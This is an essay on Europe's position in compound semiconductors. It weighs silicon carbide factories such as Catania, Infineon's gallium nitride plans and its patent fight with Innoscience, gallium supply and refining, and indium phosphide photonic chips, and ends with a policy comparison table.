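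Part of the trouble was that nobody had secured a water supply for the new factory, which left it stuck in June 2026 (Carlino, *Bruxelles spinge sui chip europei, ma a Catania manca l'acqua per produrli*, 2026). That month the company signed a contract for up to 400 cubic metres an hour, and twice that in later phases. On 30 November it signed a framework agreement with the Italian government and the unions that sets aside €5.1 billion for the campus and includes a forecast of about 2,300 more jobs there by 2034. Workers still have to vote on the agreement (Evertiq, *ST to invest €9.7 billion in Italy under new framework agreement*, 2026).

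Demand is a harder problem than water. On the assumptions used above, a 20-centimetre wafer supplies about 17 cars, so the first phase alone could equip

5,000 × 52 × 17 = 4.4 million cars a year

The full campus could supply about 13 million battery-electric cars, but buyers in the EU registered just under two million in 2025. STMicroelectronics accepts that it will need customers outside the car industry and names data centres, renewable energy, robotics and satellites. Tying the later phases to demand is therefore sensible, even if it disappoints people in Sicily.

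China, the largest market for electric cars, will not fill the gap. STMicroelectronics supplies that market through a joint factory with Sanan in Chongqing, and Chinese companies are moving from wafers into finished products. One of them, UNT, could already rank fourth in the world in silicon carbide modules, according to Yole Group's *Power SiC momentum builds as the global supply chain evolves* (2026).

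Infineon makes silicon carbide chips in Villach, Austria, and in Kulim, Malaysia, where it opened the first phase of its largest silicon carbide factory in 2024. In November 2026 it announced that it had made working devices in Villach on 30-centimetre wafers, using existing silicon equipment. It has given no date for volume production, and any saving will depend on the cost of the larger crystals these wafers require.

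### Gallium nitride after TSMC

Factories usually grow gallium nitride as a thin layer on an ordinary silicon wafer. This avoids the slow crystal growth that makes silicon carbide expensive, but gallium nitride and silicon shrink by different amounts as they cool, which can bend or crack a large wafer.

Infineon solved this for 30-centimetre wafers in 2024. It plans to start volume production in Villach by the end of 2027 and to spend €1.1 billion on it by 2034, according to Evertiq's *Infineon to invest €1.1 billion in 300mm GaN production in Villach* (2026). The Commission has approved €319 million of Austrian aid, about 29% of the cost. Infineon is using existing cleanrooms and will add machines as orders arrive, which makes the project much less risky than a new site.

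The market is still small. Infineon cites a Yole forecast that it will grow 35% a year to $3.5 billion in 2031. That implies about $580 million in 2025, roughly half of what the Villach project will cost. In July 2025 TSMC said it would stop making gallium nitride chips for customers within two years. It evidently saw better uses for its factories, and press reports blamed Chinese price competition.

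Most of that competition comes from Innoscience, a Chinese company with its own factories and roughly 30% of the world market in 2024. Patent courts are now dividing the market between it and Infineon. A final American order bans imports of Innoscience products that infringe an Infineon patent (Li, 2026, *Infineon blocks Innoscience GaN products from US market after patent win*). A Munich court has barred affected products from Germany (Chen, 2026, *Infineon wins fourth German patent ruling against Innoscience*). China's Supreme People's Court has upheld an injunction against certain Infineon products (Compound Semiconductor, *Infineon-Innoscience patent battle continues*).

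Sources quoted in *Infineon and InnoScience's GaN patent fight hardens market split* (Liu, 2026) expect the two companies to end up in separate territories. That would protect Infineon in Europe and America better than most tariffs could, but only until Innoscience designs around the patents or they expire. STMicroelectronics, another leading European chipmaker, has instead partnered with Innoscience. It owns shares in the company, and in 2025 the two agreed to use each other's factories.

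### How much gallium Europe needs

China refines about 99% of the world's new gallium and has required export licences for it since 2023. For power chips, the quantities are tiny. A layer of gallium nitride 5 micrometres thick on a 30-centimetre wafer contains about 1.8 grams of gallium. If only a quarter of the gallium that enters the machine ends up in the layer, each wafer uses about 7 grams. A factory running 10,000 wafers a month would need

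7.2 g × 120,000 wafers = about 860 kg a year

At $2,000 a kilogram, a year's supply would cost about $1.7 million. Any company that can afford a billion-euro factory can afford to stockpile that much. The company would have to store some of the metal as the purified gas source its machines use, since it couldn't use raw metal without another company to convert it.

Makers of gallium arsenide chips, which are used in phone radios and some lasers, need far more gallium because the whole wafer is made of the compound. A 15-centimetre wafer contains about 30 grams of gallium. Freiberger in Saxony is one of the world's main producers of these wafers, so a long interruption in gallium supply would hurt it much sooner than it would hurt Infineon.

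Europe could refine its own gallium. Bauxite, the ore of aluminium, contains around 50 grams of gallium per tonne, and the gallium builds up in the liquid that alumina refineries use to dissolve the ore. A refinery that processes two million tonnes of bauxite a year handles about 100 tonnes of gallium and might recover half. The Greek company Metlen plans to produce 50 tonnes a year from 2028, which it says would cover all of the EU's demand.

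Price is the main risk. Cheap Chinese gallium helped to close a German plant at Stade in 2016. If Greek gallium costs $250 a kilogram more than Chinese, covering the difference on 50 tonnes a year would cost $12.5 million. That is less than 1% of the aid for Catania, and it would remove a dependence that China has already used for leverage.

Recycling can add less gallium. Wafer makers already recover it from broken wafers and the dust from sawing, which contain a lot of it. A used phone charger contains well under a milligram, and nobody could collect and dissolve millions of them at a profit.

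### Indium phosphide and photonic chips

A photonic chip guides light through tiny channels, as an ordinary chip guides electricity through wires. A single chip built on indium phosphide can hold lasers, modulators that write data onto the light, and detectors. AI data centres need huge numbers of optical links, and in late 2025 the American laser maker Lumentum said it could not meet demand.

Europe's best-known foundry for indium phosphide chips is SMART Photonics in Eindhoven. In 2020 the Dutch government lent it €20 million so that it wouldn't have to look for money in Asia. In 2023 it raised €100 million, €60 million of it from a public growth fund and the rest from investors including ASML and NXP. That is very little by chip industry standards, but indium phosphide factories are small. The material is brittle, and most of the factories use wafers 10 centimetres or less across.

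The American company Coherent makes indium phosphide chips on 15-centimetre wafers in Järfälla, Sweden. STMicroelectronics is bringing silicon photonic chips it developed with Amazon into production in Crolles. A modern factory that uses 30-centimetre wafers can make these silicon chips, but their lasers have to come from elsewhere.

The EU funds pilot lines for both photonic and power chips. PIXEurope, coordinated by the research institute ICFO near Barcelona, has about €380 million for photonic chips, including an indium phosphide line in Eindhoven. A line for silicon carbide and gallium nitride power chips, led by Italy's research council in Catania, has about €360 million. PIXEurope is probably the more useful of the two, because Infineon and STMicroelectronics can develop power chips in their own factories, while a photonics start-up has few places to make its first hundred wafers. The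 European Commission also wants to add photonic circuits to the research programme of the Chips Act 2.0.

Indium phosphide wafers are a weak point for Europe. Sumitomo Electric and JX of Japan and the American company AXT supply most of them, and AXT makes its wafers in Beijing. China has required licences for indium phosphide exports since February 2025, and AXT's customers had to wait months for deliveries that year. InPACT, a small French producer, could expand, but it would need long-term orders first.

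### The four questions for each material

| Question | Silicon carbide | Gallium nitride | Indium phosphide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does Europe already do this well? | Yes, in devices and modules; less so in crystals | Infineon does, though Innoscience sells more | Excellent research; small factories |
| Would European buyers fill the factory? | Carmakers would fill part of Catania | Only with orders from data centres and Asian electronics makers | Hardly; most demand comes from American data centres |
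| Can a subsidy close the cost gap? | Yes for chip factories; crystals would need continuing support | Probably, since larger wafers also cut costs | Perhaps, if production grows enough to improve yield |
| Who could still cut it off? | China through wafers, though Japan, America and Germany also make them | China through gallium, which is cheap to stockpile | China and Japan through wafers |

Europe's case for competing is strongest in silicon carbide, but it already has, or is building, more chip capacity than its carmakers need. Another large factory would mostly compete with the one in Catania. Crystal production deserves more attention, because device makers have good commercial reasons to buy the cheapest wafers and could end up with only Chinese suppliers. At 2024 prices, buying a third of their wafers outside China would add about $13 to the cost of a car. Carmakers could require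 this in their contracts without waiting for a subsidy.

In gallium nitride, Infineon needs orders more than public money. A small public investment would be better spent on indium phosphide, where demand is growing faster than supply and a few hundred million euros could make a noticeable difference to factories. The first large customers will almost certainly be American, so a European foundry will have to win orders from companies that can also buy from Coherent and Lumentum.
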